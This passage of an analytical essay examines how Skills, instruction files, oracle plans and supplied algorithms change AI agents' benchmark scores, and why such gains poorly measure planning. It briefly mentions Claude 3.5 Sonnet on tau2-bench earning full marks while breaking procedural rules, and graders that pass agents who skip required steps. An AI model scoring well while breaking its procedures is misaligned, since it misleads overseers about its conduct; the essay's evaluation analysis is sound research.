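GPT-5.5 in OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%. Its normalized gain is (67.3 − 51.5)/(100 − 51.5) = 15.8/48.5, or 32.6%, which means its failures fell by about a third.

| Model and harness | Without Skills | With Skills | Gain in points (rank of 18) | Normalized gain (rank of 18) |
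|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 (1) | 38.1% (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 (2) | 38.7% (1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenHands | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 (4) | 31.8% (7) |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 (6) | 37.0% (3) |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 (11) | 20.5% (joint 12) |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 (12) | 32.6% (5) |
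| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 (18) | 4.9% (18) |

GPT-5.5 in OpenHands moves up from 12th place to 5th, and DeepSeek V4 Pro drops from 4th to 7th. MiniMax M2.7 gained a point more than GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, but it started with far more failures, so its normalized gain is much smaller. A firm that wants to know how many more jobs will get done needs the raw gain. Normalized gain makes agents with different baselines easier to compare, but it treats every remaining failure as fixable by a Skill and can make a small improvement near 100% look large.

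Neither number measures planning, and neither does the ratio from the two-factor model, which is 51.5/67.3, or 77%, for GPT-5.5 in OpenHands and 16.0/20.1, or 80%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. If the ratio did measure planning, the weakest pairing in the benchmark would plan slightly better than the one with the highest guided score. More likely, Flash Lite's guided score is low because it opened no Skills in more than half of its guided runs.

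### Steps, facts, file formats and scripts

We can't draw conclusions about planning from these gains without knowing how much of them came from the steps. Another benchmark, *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes a clear example of a step that an agent often missed without a skill. It tested 98 public skills on ten programming tasks each. Ten of the tasks used a testing tool that the agent first had to install. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the tool on four of the ten, and on the other six it submitted code without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed the tool and ran the tests on all ten, and the average share of checks passed rose by 41 percentage points. Three other pairings of model and harness installed the tool on nine or ten of the tasks without the skill, and the skill did not consistently improve their results.

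Several of the largest gains in SkillsBench had more to do with facts supplied by the Skills. One task is to find the distance from an earthquake to the nearest boundary of a tectonic plate. The grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of 3,878.27 km, a figure from one particular map projection. The Skill names this projection, which is missing from the task description. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, ran the benchmark's grader on three answers for the same earthquake, each calculated by a different method, and only the answer using that projection passed. The great-circle distance, the shortest distance over the Earth's surface, was 3,552.98 km and failed.

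Li and colleagues describe a failed run on this task in which the agent answered 3,562 km. They say it used the correct formula but the wrong point on the plate boundary. However, that formula gives great-circle distances, so the agent would have failed even with the right point. It could not have known that the formula was unsuitable, just as the uninformed agent at the refund desk could not have known about the $100 limit.

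A task on protein data requires formulas in an Excel workbook, but its grader reads only the results stored with the formulas. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests and the one without them passed three, although Excel would have calculated the results when opening either file. The Skill includes an instruction to recalculate the workbook before saving it. This is sensible, but an agent that skips it may still have understood the analysis.

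The description of a third task, on flood risk, does not define a flood, but the Skill does, and the grader requires a fixed number of flooded stations and days. All three tasks are in natural science, the domain with the largest gain. In Li and colleagues' figures, success on each rose by 65 to 67 points. Without these tasks, the average gain in natural science would fall from 28.8 points to about 19, close to the gain in cybersecurity. In the slightly different set of public runs that Zhang and Long analysed, dropping the three tasks lowers the average gain from 17.6 points to 15.3. Some of the help on these tasks was surely real guidance, so these drops are upper limits on how much the three hidden requirements contributed. But Zhang and Long did not examine every task, and they left the two with the next-largest gains for later work.

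One of those two tasks, which involves replaying requests through a language model's cache, has the largest gain in Li and colleagues' results, from 1.9% to 94.4%. Its Skill includes a ready-made script with tuned default settings, so an agent that runs the script has less to plan and much less to execute. The two-factor model doesn't fit a Skill like this because it assumes that guidance supplies only the plan.

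Skills also give the model more text to read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so they cannot rule out that the extra context itself helped. Other experiments make that explanation unlikely. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) gave nine model configurations data-science problems to answer in one attempt. They solved 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with a model-written skill and 66.9% with an equally long guide to setting up office supplies. Neither the skills nor the added length improved results in this experiment.

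*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tested the effect of content more directly, using pairs of skills with the same scope, one containing a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. On 30 tasks, the agent succeeded 23% of the time without a skill, 40% with the correct version and 20% with the incorrect one. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) reports that rewording or renaming a skill mostly preserved its effect, but replacing the instructions under the same name removed the largest gains.

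How the same content is arranged may matter a little. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the Skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks both as one long file and as a short file that points to others. With the split version, agents opened more than three times as many files per run and succeeded in 17 more of 410 runs, though the difference in successes may be due to chance.

### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

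Li and colleagues added a third condition for three of the pairings. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote Skills for that type of work, with instructions not to solve the task. An agent then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those Skills. All three pairings did worse than with no Skills. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code fell by 8.1 points to 34.9%, GPT-5.5 in Codex by 11.3 points to 35.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI by 11.5 points to 24.5%.

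The agents did better in the runs without Skills, where they also had to plan for themselves, so bad planning alone doesn't explain the result in the third condition. That condition also requires them to write general instructions for a reader who knows nothing of their reasoning.

In ten of the twelve runs that Li and colleagues examined in Codex and Gemini CLI, the hand-over between sessions failed because the second session never opened or mentioned the Skills. The quality of the written plan could not have affected those runs. The failures also make the drop harder to explain, because an agent that ignores its Skills should do about as well as an agent that has none. Missing runs could account for at most about one point of the drop for GPT-5.5 and three for Gemini. The researchers picked the twelve runs for their extreme results, so agents may have opened the Skills more often in other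 runs.

In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one run. On a task to convert a 3D model, the first session produced a correct file while exploring, but left it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task. The run ended before the second session produced anything.

When the second session did use a Skill, it could repeat the Skill's errors. For a task about a scanned object, the first session wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres, and the second calculated a mass a thousand times off the expected value. This is an uncertain example of bad planning, since the maintainers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading. The clearest success, on a task about an unstable web page, is also weak evidence of good planning, because the Skill was essentially an answer key. It listed the faulty components and every identifier that the tests would check.

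### Tasks on which Skills lowered the score

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the expert-written Skills. Li and colleagues compared pairs of runs on these tasks and found three patterns. Some Skills prescribed an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, as in a task on adaptive cruise control. Some gave a generic procedure that replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by default. Others required a tool or format that the agent could not debug.

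These explanations are plausible, but the losses are small. The largest, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs out of 54. Zhang and Long found statistically significant gains on 30 tasks and no significant losses, but with three runs per condition, their test could easily miss losses smaller than roughly 24 to 30 points.

They therefore used some of the runs to pick out the combinations of task and pairing in which Skills seemed to do harm, then measured the loss for those combinations in the remaining runs. The average loss was 55.6 points in the first set of runs but only 6.9 in the second (95% interval 0.7 to 12.9). Skills do seem to hurt sometimes, but most of the apparent harm was noise, and the data aren't enough to identify the tasks on which it was real.

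The exam-scheduling task, which had one of the two largest losses, shows how hard it is to confirm a pattern. In the runs that Zhang and Long could check, agents ran out of time about as often with the Skill (25 of 46) as without it (23 of 46), even though the Skill recommends an optimisation model with 245,436 yes-or-no variables and the reference solution uses a much lighter search.

Han and colleagues give a clearer example of harm. They asked agents to create four workflow files in a named folder. Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code put the files there and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it followed a template that gave a different location for the same kind of file, and it failed 14 of the 16 checks. The agent wrongly followed the skill's general procedure over the task's specific instruction.

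### Which tasks and Skills entered the benchmark

To keep answers out of the Skills, Li and colleagues required contributors to base them on existing expertise and write them for a whole class of tasks. An automated check and human reviewers searched each Skill for the task's filenames, constants, expected outputs and solution commands, and rejected submissions that leaked them.

These checks do not catch a general rule that is needed to pass the tests. The map projection and the advice to recalculate a workbook are acceptable in a Skill because both would be useful in other tasks, but the task descriptions should have included them. Zhang and Long have published corrected descriptions for the three tasks but have not yet rerun the agents using those descriptions.

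The average gain of 16.6 points is not an estimate of what Skills add to professional work in general, because the benchmark's maintainers ran candidate tasks with and without Skills and rejected those that showed no measurable difference. They accepted 87 of 400 submissions. If Skills added 30 points on half of all professional tasks and nothing on the other half, the true average gain would be 15 points, but a benchmark that kept only the tasks with a difference would report 30. The rule makes sense for comparing how well agents use Skills, since a task on which Skills never matter can't show which agent uses them better.

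The Skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for Skills in public collections. The benchmark's conditions may be closer to those of a firm that writes careful Skills only for jobs its agent does badly.

Han and colleagues started from public skills and had a model write tasks to exercise each one, without selecting tasks by the difference the skill made. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, skills raised the average share of checks passed only from 76.6% to 76.9%, and 92 of the 98 skills had no detectable effect. Four helped and two did harm, but a test at the 5% level could flag about five of 98 skills by chance, so some of these six results are probably false positives. Selection may not be the only reason the results differ from those of SkillsBench. All the tasks were in software engineering, where models already know most of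 the procedures, and each task description listed its acceptance criteria, which left fewer facts for a skill to supply.

Researchers can reintroduce selection bias even when the original benchmark avoided it. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) tests a method for improving skills on 70 SWE-Skills-Bench tasks where agents had done poorly both without a skill and with skills they wrote themselves. Some of those poor results were presumably bad luck, so scores on these tasks would tend to rise in new runs whatever skill the agent received.

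### Security exercises and instruction files

Reports that written guidance makes no difference can be as hard to interpret as reports of large gains. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 180 runs of one agent on 15 security exercises, with four amounts of documentation. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs (77.8%) with only its tool descriptions and in 39 of 45 (86.7%) with the fullest documentation. The 8.9-point difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval (−6.8 to 24.6 points) includes both zero and the average gain in SkillsBench.

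The baseline was high, with only ten failures, and there were four fewer with the fullest documentation. That is a normalized gain of 40%, higher than for any pairing in SkillsBench. Chacko and colleagues suggest that precise feedback from the agent's tools gave it the help that Skills would otherwise provide. This may be right, but they did not vary the feedback, and they acknowledge that the exercises may have been too easy for the documentation to matter.

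Larger tests cover the instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md, that programmers keep in their projects for coding agents. Such a file typically describes the project's layout, tools and conventions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects that already had one. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which was not significant (*p* = 0.21). Files that the agents generated lowered it by 2 points, also not significantly, and raised costs by 23%.

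The agents followed the files' instructions, but this had little effect on their success rates. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. An evaluator who saw only the success rates might wrongly conclude that the agents had disregarded the instructions.

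Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no effect on success, using Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks. With so few tasks, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect. Agents that came close to passing usually failed because they lacked the skill to build the feature, which nothing in the context file would have supplied.

One file did save time. It warned that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its instructions, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its attempts were about a quarter shorter. This result comes from five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. But a project's developers might write such a file to get this kind of benefit, and a comparison of success rates would not measure it.

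## Customer service and table questions with the correct plan supplied

A Skill or an instruction file covers a whole class of tasks, so the agent still has to work out which parts apply to its current task. Some evaluators supply an oracle plan, which gives the exact steps that solve the particular task. If the agent fails with an oracle plan, a bad plan can't be the reason. If the agent does better with the plan, the result is harder to interpret, because an oracle plan can contain information that no agent could have had at the start.

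### Repairing a phone through its owner

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested oracle plans in technical support for a mobile carrier. This is the benchmark on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet often earned full marks while breaking procedural rules. In its telecom tasks, a second language model plays the customer. The agent has 13 tools for the carrier's records, and the customer has 30 for inspecting the phone and changing its settings. Neither can use the other's tools, and the customer uses one only when the agent asks. According to an audit in *Global Coherence* (2026), both have to act in 71 of the 114 tasks.

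A program assembles each task from small faults. Every fault comes with functions that cause it, tool calls that repair it, and assertions that check the final state. In one task, the program turns on airplane mode and loosens the SIM card of a customer named John Smith, who then calls to report that his phone shows "No Service".

In a sample run, the agent looks up Smith's account and asks him whether airplane mode is on and whether he has any signal. Smith's tool shows two problems, airplane mode and an invalid SIM card, but he mentions only the first. The agent has him turn airplane mode off, which doesn't restore the signal. It then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone does not recognise it, and has him take it out and put it back. The signal returns. After the call, an assertion checks that the phone's service status is "connected", and the task counts as solved.

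The telecom tasks use only such assertions for grading, so an agent could skip the required identification of the customer and still pass. The agent also had to do some planning, even with the carrier's manual in its instructions. The manual prescribes reinserting a SIM card whose status is "Missing", but has no entry for "invalid".

### The three modes

| Mode | Set-up | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
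| Default | The agent guides the customer | 34% | 42% |
| No user | The agent controls all the tools itself | about 52% | about 67% |
| Oracle plan | Default, plus the correct tool calls for agent and customer | Higher than default | Higher than default, by a larger margin |

Barres and colleagues ran every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The percentages are average success rates, not the stricter pass^k. They attribute the difference between the oracle-plan and default modes to the reasoning load, since an agent given the plan only has to get known steps carried out. They attribute the difference between the no-user and default modes, 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, to the difficulty of communicating with someone who shares control.

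Each difference also includes the effect of information that the plan supplies. The oracle plan for Smith's phone consists of two calls, one to turn off airplane mode and one to reseat the SIM card. No agent could have written that plan when Smith called, however well it reasons, because the state of the phone was still unknown. The plan therefore supplies the result of the diagnosis, much as the refund procedure supplied the $100 limit. It also reduces the need for communication, because an agent that already knows about the SIM card is unaffected if Smith forgets to mention it.

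In the no-user mode, the agent performs the customer's actions itself, but other things change as well. The agent receives a ticket that summarises the problem and states what will count as a solution, whereas in the default mode it has to get such details from the customer. Its policy document is reworded so that "ask the user to do X" becomes "perform X". The mode also removes the simulated customer's errors, which made the task impossible to complete in three of the 50 telecom conversations that annotators read.

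The choice of model to play the customer can greatly affect an agent's score. Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom*, a collection of published results, lists HyperCLOVA X 32B Think at 65.1% with GPT-4.1 as the customer and at 92.3% with GPT-5.1. That 27-point difference is larger than the gap that Barres and colleagues attribute to communication. GPT-5.1 as the agent scored about 81% with either customer. The drop in score due to communication thus seems to depend on the pair of models, and an evaluator who reports it for the agent alone should at least repeat the test with a second customer.

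The benchmark also requires only a limited kind of communication. Sierra, the company behind it, explains in its announcement, *τ²-bench*, that an agent can't just tell a customer to turn on data roaming, but must make sure the customer can find the setting. However, the simulated customer doesn't have to find anything, because it has a tool that turns roaming on in one call. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly model the knowledge gap between experts and novices.

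A fourth mode, in which the agent controls all the tools and also has the correct plan, could have separated the two factors better. Any failure in that mode would be a failure to execute known steps, with no customer involved. This mode would also show whether the plan helps as much without a customer as with one. If the plan helps less without a customer, part of its benefit in the default mode comes from easier communication.

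The results for long tasks suggest what such a test might find. In the default mode, success fell to nearly zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The no-user mode had an advantage of 30 to 40 points on short tasks, but less than 20 on long ones. Agents with full control of the phone therefore still failed most of the long tasks, and problems communicating with a user can't have caused those failures.

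The oracle plan helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. This could mean that o4-mini is worse at planning, which is the usual interpretation, or that it is better at using the plan, as Barres and colleagues suggest. Both explanations fit the two-factor model. Theirs is more natural because o4-mini also did better in both modes without the plan, but the larger gain alone does not support it over the other.

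### A workflow that made the correct plan less useful

Agents in all three modes also had a policy document, and Barres and colleagues wrote two versions of its technical support section. The original version is a manual that describes how cellular service, mobile data and picture messaging work, and gives a check and a remedy for each common fault. The workflow version adds more specific guidance for handling each type of complaint, including a decision graph.

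The workflow version slightly improved both models' results in the default and no-user modes, but worsened them when the agents also had the oracle plan. Barres and colleagues had not expected this decline, and suggest that the workflow may confuse an agent that already has the right sequence of actions.

Confusion could take at least two forms. The agent might follow the workflow instead of the plan and leave out some planned repairs, or it might try to follow both. With Smith's phone, trying to follow both would mean asking him to run checks that the plan had already made unnecessary, and each extra exchange would give him another chance to leave something out. Transcripts of the failed runs could distinguish the two forms, because planned calls would be missing in the first case, while in the second the calls would be there but the conversations would be longer.

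The longer or more complicated text might also have distracted the agents, whatever it contained. Huang's experiment with the office-supplies guide is weak evidence against this, and researchers could test it here by replacing the workflow with irrelevant text of the same length. The result could also be due to chance, since both models worked on the same 114 tasks and a few unlucky ones could affect both averages.

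The most likely cause seems to be a real conflict between the two documents, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a skill's template instead of the task's instruction. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that heuristics an agent had drawn from its earlier attempts improved its scores on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks but slightly lowered them on telecom tasks. One proposed reason is that the telecom tasks combine faults in so many ways that a heuristic rarely fits the specific combination. A general workflow has the same weakness when the agent already has a plan for the exact combination.

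Researchers may not need new runs to investigate this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench*, part of a database of test results, includes the trials from the original telecom experiments, item by item. Researchers could at least use these to check whether the losses were concentrated in tasks where the workflow and the plan ordered the repairs differently.

Changing a background document changed the score, even though the models, tasks and plans stayed the same. Whatever the cause, this makes it harder to treat the score with a correct plan as a measure of execution.

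### Telecom scores since 2025

The scores of 34% and 42% are now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a ranking based on the company's own test runs, has JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at the top with 99.1% each, and the Stanford database lists the benchmark as saturated. Later releases corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks but left the telecom tasks unchanged, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), so easier tasks don't explain the rise. Improvements to the simulated customers may explain some of it.

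For these models, an oracle plan or control of the customer's tools could add at most 0.9 points, so comparing the modes can show little difference. A gain that small would mean that the agent does not need the plan on these tasks, but it would not establish that the agent plans well.

Smaller models can still fail often. Qwen3.5-9B ran out of steps on 52.6% of the telecom tasks in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026). Strong models can also fail when the tasks change. *Global Coherence* altered some telecom tasks so that, for example, a fact in the carrier's records changed after the agent had read it, or a completed repair silently came undone. On five tasks designed to need a new kind of safeguard, a GPT-6 model succeeded in only 28% of runs without the safeguard and in all runs with it. On seven other tasks, it succeeded in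 63% of runs without the safeguard, though one of the seven had a faulty success criterion that no run could meet.

These altered tasks also expose an assumption behind oracle plans, which is that only the agent and the customer change anything during the support call. If a repair comes undone halfway through, an agent that follows the fixed list of tool calls perfectly will fail, while one that notices the change and departs from the list may succeed.

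The maintainers have since moved to a broader framework, which they named τ³-bench in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. Artificial Analysis now also runs the framework's banking test, in which the agent has to find the information it needs in a large, unstructured knowledge base. An evaluator could vary the guidance in this test by giving the agent the relevant passages, which would supply the facts but not the sequence of actions.

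### Comparing a model's own plan with the correct one

None of the τ²-bench modes gives the agent a wrong or mediocre plan in the same form as the correct one, so the gain from the oracle plan combines the effect of that particular plan with the effect of having any plan. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *SciTaRC*, a benchmark of 371 questions about tables in scientific papers, mostly on artificial intelligence. An expert wrote a step-by-step plan for each question.

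The plans use five operations: select values, compute, loop over items, branch on a condition, and return the answer. For a simple question, such as how far the second-best model scored below GPT-4, the plan is to select all the models' scores, sort them, subtract the second-best from GPT-4's, and return the difference. The average plan has about ten instructions and the longest has 27.

Wang and colleagues tested four models in three settings. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it wrote its own plan using the five operations, then answered in a fresh session that contained the plan. In the third, the session contained the expert's plan instead. The last two settings had the same instructions for using the plan, so only the plan differed. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders more than 95% of the time on a sample of 245 questions.

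| Model | Direct answer | Own plan | Correct plan | Correct plan minus direct | Correct plan minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.3% | 23.2% | 27.5% | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 41.5% | 36.1% | 45.8% | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.7% | 34.8% | 45.3% | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-80B | 49.3% | 41.8% | 49.1% | −0.2 | 7.3 |

An evaluator with only the direct answers and the correct-plan answers would conclude that Qwen3-80B has nothing to gain from a better plan. The middle setting contradicts this. The with-and-without difference is the sum of two others:

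$$\text{correct} - \text{direct} = (\text{own} - \text{direct}) + (\text{correct} - \text{own})$$

For Qwen3-80B, this is −0.2 = −7.5 + 7.3. Working from its own written plan lowered the model's score by 7.5 points, and replacing that plan with the expert's raised it by 7.3. The simple comparison shows neither effect because the two nearly cancel.

The ratio from the two-factor model fails more visibly here, because dividing Qwen3-80B's direct score by its correct-plan score gives 49.3/49.1, or 100.4%, which can't be the probability of an adequate plan. The assumption of equal execution is doubtful, since a model that answers directly doesn't have to follow a list of operations it didn't write. Dividing the own-plan score by the correct-plan score gives 85%, and this comparison at least keeps the form of the plan and the instructions the same.

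That figure applies to plans a model writes in advance, which may be worse than the approach it takes when it answers directly. Three of the four models did worse with their own plans than with none. Their plans may have been poor, or following any written plan may have made them less accurate. They may also have lost useful information from writing the plan when they started a fresh session, as seems to have happened to some of the agents that wrote their own Skills.

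### Right answers that a correct plan turned wrong

Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. They call the loss a "compliance cost" and argue that a rigid plan disrupts a general-purpose model's own way of reasoning, particularly on easy questions. They support this with a further test on 369 of the questions, in which they gave four models two worked examples along with the correct plan. Llama-3.3-70B got 71 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with no help, and Qwen3-30B got 52 such questions wrong.

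These counts overstate the harm done by the plans because the worked examples changed at the same time. A third condition, with the examples but not the plan, is a fairer baseline.

| Model | No help | Two examples | Two examples and the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 44.4% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.1% | 28.7% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.4% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.5% | 25.7% | 35.2% |

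Llama's score fell by 5.4 points with the examples alone, and adding the plan then raised it by 0.3 points. None of the four models did worse on average with the plan than with the examples alone. The plan may still have made some correct answers wrong while fixing others, but some answers would also change if a model tried the same question twice. The software-repair experiments showed how large such variation can be. Without repeated runs, we can't conclude that the plan made the 71 and 52 answers wrong.

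### Whether the remaining failures are failures of execution

Even with the correct plan, none of the four models in the main test answered half of the questions correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. Qwen2.5-Coder failed more than 65% of the questions with both its own plan and the correct one, and the correct plan turned a wrong answer into a right one on only about 12%.

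This is strong evidence that these models need more than a good plan, but "execution" here includes several different tasks. The model has to find the right rows in a table written in LaTeX, the typesetting language of the original papers, and work out what an instruction refers to when the plan leaves it implicit. The coding models also had to turn the plan into a working Python program, while the others reasoned in words. A program that misreads the table counts as an execution failure, but it is weak evidence that the same model couldn't follow the steps another way.

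Some language models can score higher than 49% on these questions. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 answered 76.8% directly, but neither was included in the planning test. The plans might help stronger models less because those models need them less, or more because they execute them better.

The plans also supply some interpretation of the questions. One question asks which models used without task-specific training "outperform any of the fine-tuned models", which could mean beating at least one of them or beating all of them. The expert's plan resolves this by comparing each candidate with the best fine-tuned score. A model that took the other meaning might write a sound plan and still get the answer wrong. Such cases may be rare, since two reviewers checked every question, but misunderstanding in general is common. Wang and colleagues read 98 failures by DeepSeek-V3.2 and traced 73% to a misreading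 of the question or the table. The gap between a model's own plan and the correct one therefore measures understanding of the question as well as skill at arranging steps.

### What table questions leave out

A table question is in some ways ideal for this comparison because the model has all the data from the start. A complete plan is possible before any work begins, and the model's plan and the expert's are based on the same information. By contrast, what the agent on the phone to John Smith learns depends on its first question, and its next step depends on the answer.

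SciTaRC therefore provides little evidence about the other kind of planning that Sun and colleagues distinguished, which is choosing the next action based on the results so far. The models it tests never have to detect that a tool has failed, recover from a mistake that changed the database, or abandon a plan that new information has made obsolete. They may have to carry intermediate results through a long calculation, but nothing else changes during the calculation.

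The design could still work for agents if the correct plan contained no hidden facts. In the telecom tasks, the agent and an expert would each write a plan from the policy document before the call, with a branch for each thing the agent might find out. The expert would know no more about the phone than the agent does. The agent would then receive each plan under identical instructions. Using the present oracle plan would make the comparison unfair, because its writer already knows about the loose SIM card.

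## Puzzles and long calculations with the method supplied

Some puzzles, unlike phone repairs, have no hidden facts, because the rules and the starting position determine which moves are correct. If a model did better when given the method, that would therefore be fairly clean evidence about planning. In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) supplied the method for two puzzles and found no gain.

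### Two puzzles, with and without the algorithm

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method is recursive. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. This takes $M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1$ moves, with $M(1) = 1$, so $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

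Checker Jumping starts with $n$ red checkers on the left of a row, $n$ blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, so four checkers of each colour take 24.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The models had no tools and had to list every move in a single answer, so they never saw the result of a move before choosing the next. A simulator checked the list, and any illegal move made the answer fail.

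Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time, but the reasoning models' success rates began to collapse at seven or eight disks. When the researchers added pseudocode for a solution to the prompt, success still collapsed at about the same size as before in both puzzles. They had expected finding a solution to take far more computation than carrying one out. Because the pseudocode did not help, they inferred that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as working them out.

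### Output limits and a program that solves the puzzle

Lawsen (2025) blames the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Claude Opus. A move takes about ten tokens to write. Fifteen disks need $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ moves, or about 328,000 tokens, which is more than five times the 64,000-token limit, so even a model that planned and executed perfectly would score zero. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which leaves some room for reasoning, but thirteen need about 82,000.

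Models may also stop long before the limit. In one replication that Lawsen cites, a model broke off its list with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that checks only the list would count this as a failure to solve the puzzle.

Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They mostly wrote correct programs, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. Lawsen concludes that the models understood the solution and that the original test had measured their willingness to type it out.

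The programs show that the models had the method. They are weaker evidence of planning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a stock example in programming courses and a model can reproduce the program from memory. They are no evidence of execution, since a computer would carry out the moves. But they matter a great deal for the with-and-without comparison, because they show that the pseudocode Shojaee and colleagues supplied was close to something the models could already write, much as Devstral-small already had most of the standard plan for fixing a bug.

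The comment also pointed out a clear mistake in the scoring of a third puzzle, about crossing a river. The models received zero for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs of people, which have no solution when the boat holds three.

### Apple's reply and the Checker Jumping test

The revised version of the Apple study drops the unsolvable river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. It defends the main finding by arguing that the collapse comes too early for the output limit to explain, since eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this point and suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write.

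The position of the first error is harder to explain by an output limit. Models typically made their first error around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and around move 100 with ten. A lack of space can't explain why a model would put a large disk on a small one at move 40. Random sampling doesn't explain the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with the usual random sampling, but collapsed at that size when it always picked the most likely next token.

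Shojaee and colleagues use the Checker Jumping test to answer the objection that models already know the Tower of Hanoi. Checker Jumping seems less familiar and needs fewer moves, so a model that lacked the method should have gained from receiving it, but there was no meaningful gain here either.

This reply is weaker because the supplied algorithm does not tell the models which moves to make. It is a backtracking search that goes through the board, tries each possible move, continues from there, and returns to an earlier position when it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to find the solution by trial and error, so it still does most of the planning in the guided condition. A model that searches poorly but executes perfectly could easily show no gain from the algorithm.

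In *LEAD*, a later study of the same puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supply a much more useful method. In the prompt, they describe the patterns that make the puzzle impossible to finish and tell the model to choose any legal move that avoids them. A player who does this never has to backtrack. Pushkin and Abbé always supply the method, so their experiment has no unguided score for comparison.

We also don't know how closely the models in the Apple study followed the pseudocode. The prompt allowed them to use it "as a scratchpad", which left them free to ignore it, and the researchers did not score compliance. In response to the program test, the researchers say they want to study reasoning and not just obtain answers, as a teacher might ask for an integral by hand when software could do it. That aim is fair, but in the same reply they acknowledge that standard solutions to their puzzles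 probably appear in the training data, which is a good reason to expect no gain from supplying one.

### What a gain of zero can show

In the two-factor model, the guidance gain is zero if the agent always has an adequate plan or never executes one correctly. At ten disks, runs fail even with the algorithm, so the gain must be zero however well the model plans. At three disks, nearly every run succeeds without help, so the gain must also be about zero. The gain is therefore informative only at sizes in between.

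The Apple study has 25 samples per puzzle size, so the 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 28 percentage points when success rates are near 50%. A real gain of 15 points at seven disks could easily go unnoticed.

| Explanation | Why the gain would be near zero | A test that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had already learned the algorithm | The supplied copy adds nothing | Ask for the algorithm, or invent a puzzle with new rules |
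| The answer is too long, or the model stops early | Long runs fail in both conditions | Count lists that stop without an illegal move |
| Small errors add up over many moves | The model makes them in both conditions | Ask for one move at a time from a correct position |
| The model ignored the algorithm | Both conditions are in effect unguided | Compare the written reasoning with the algorithm's steps |

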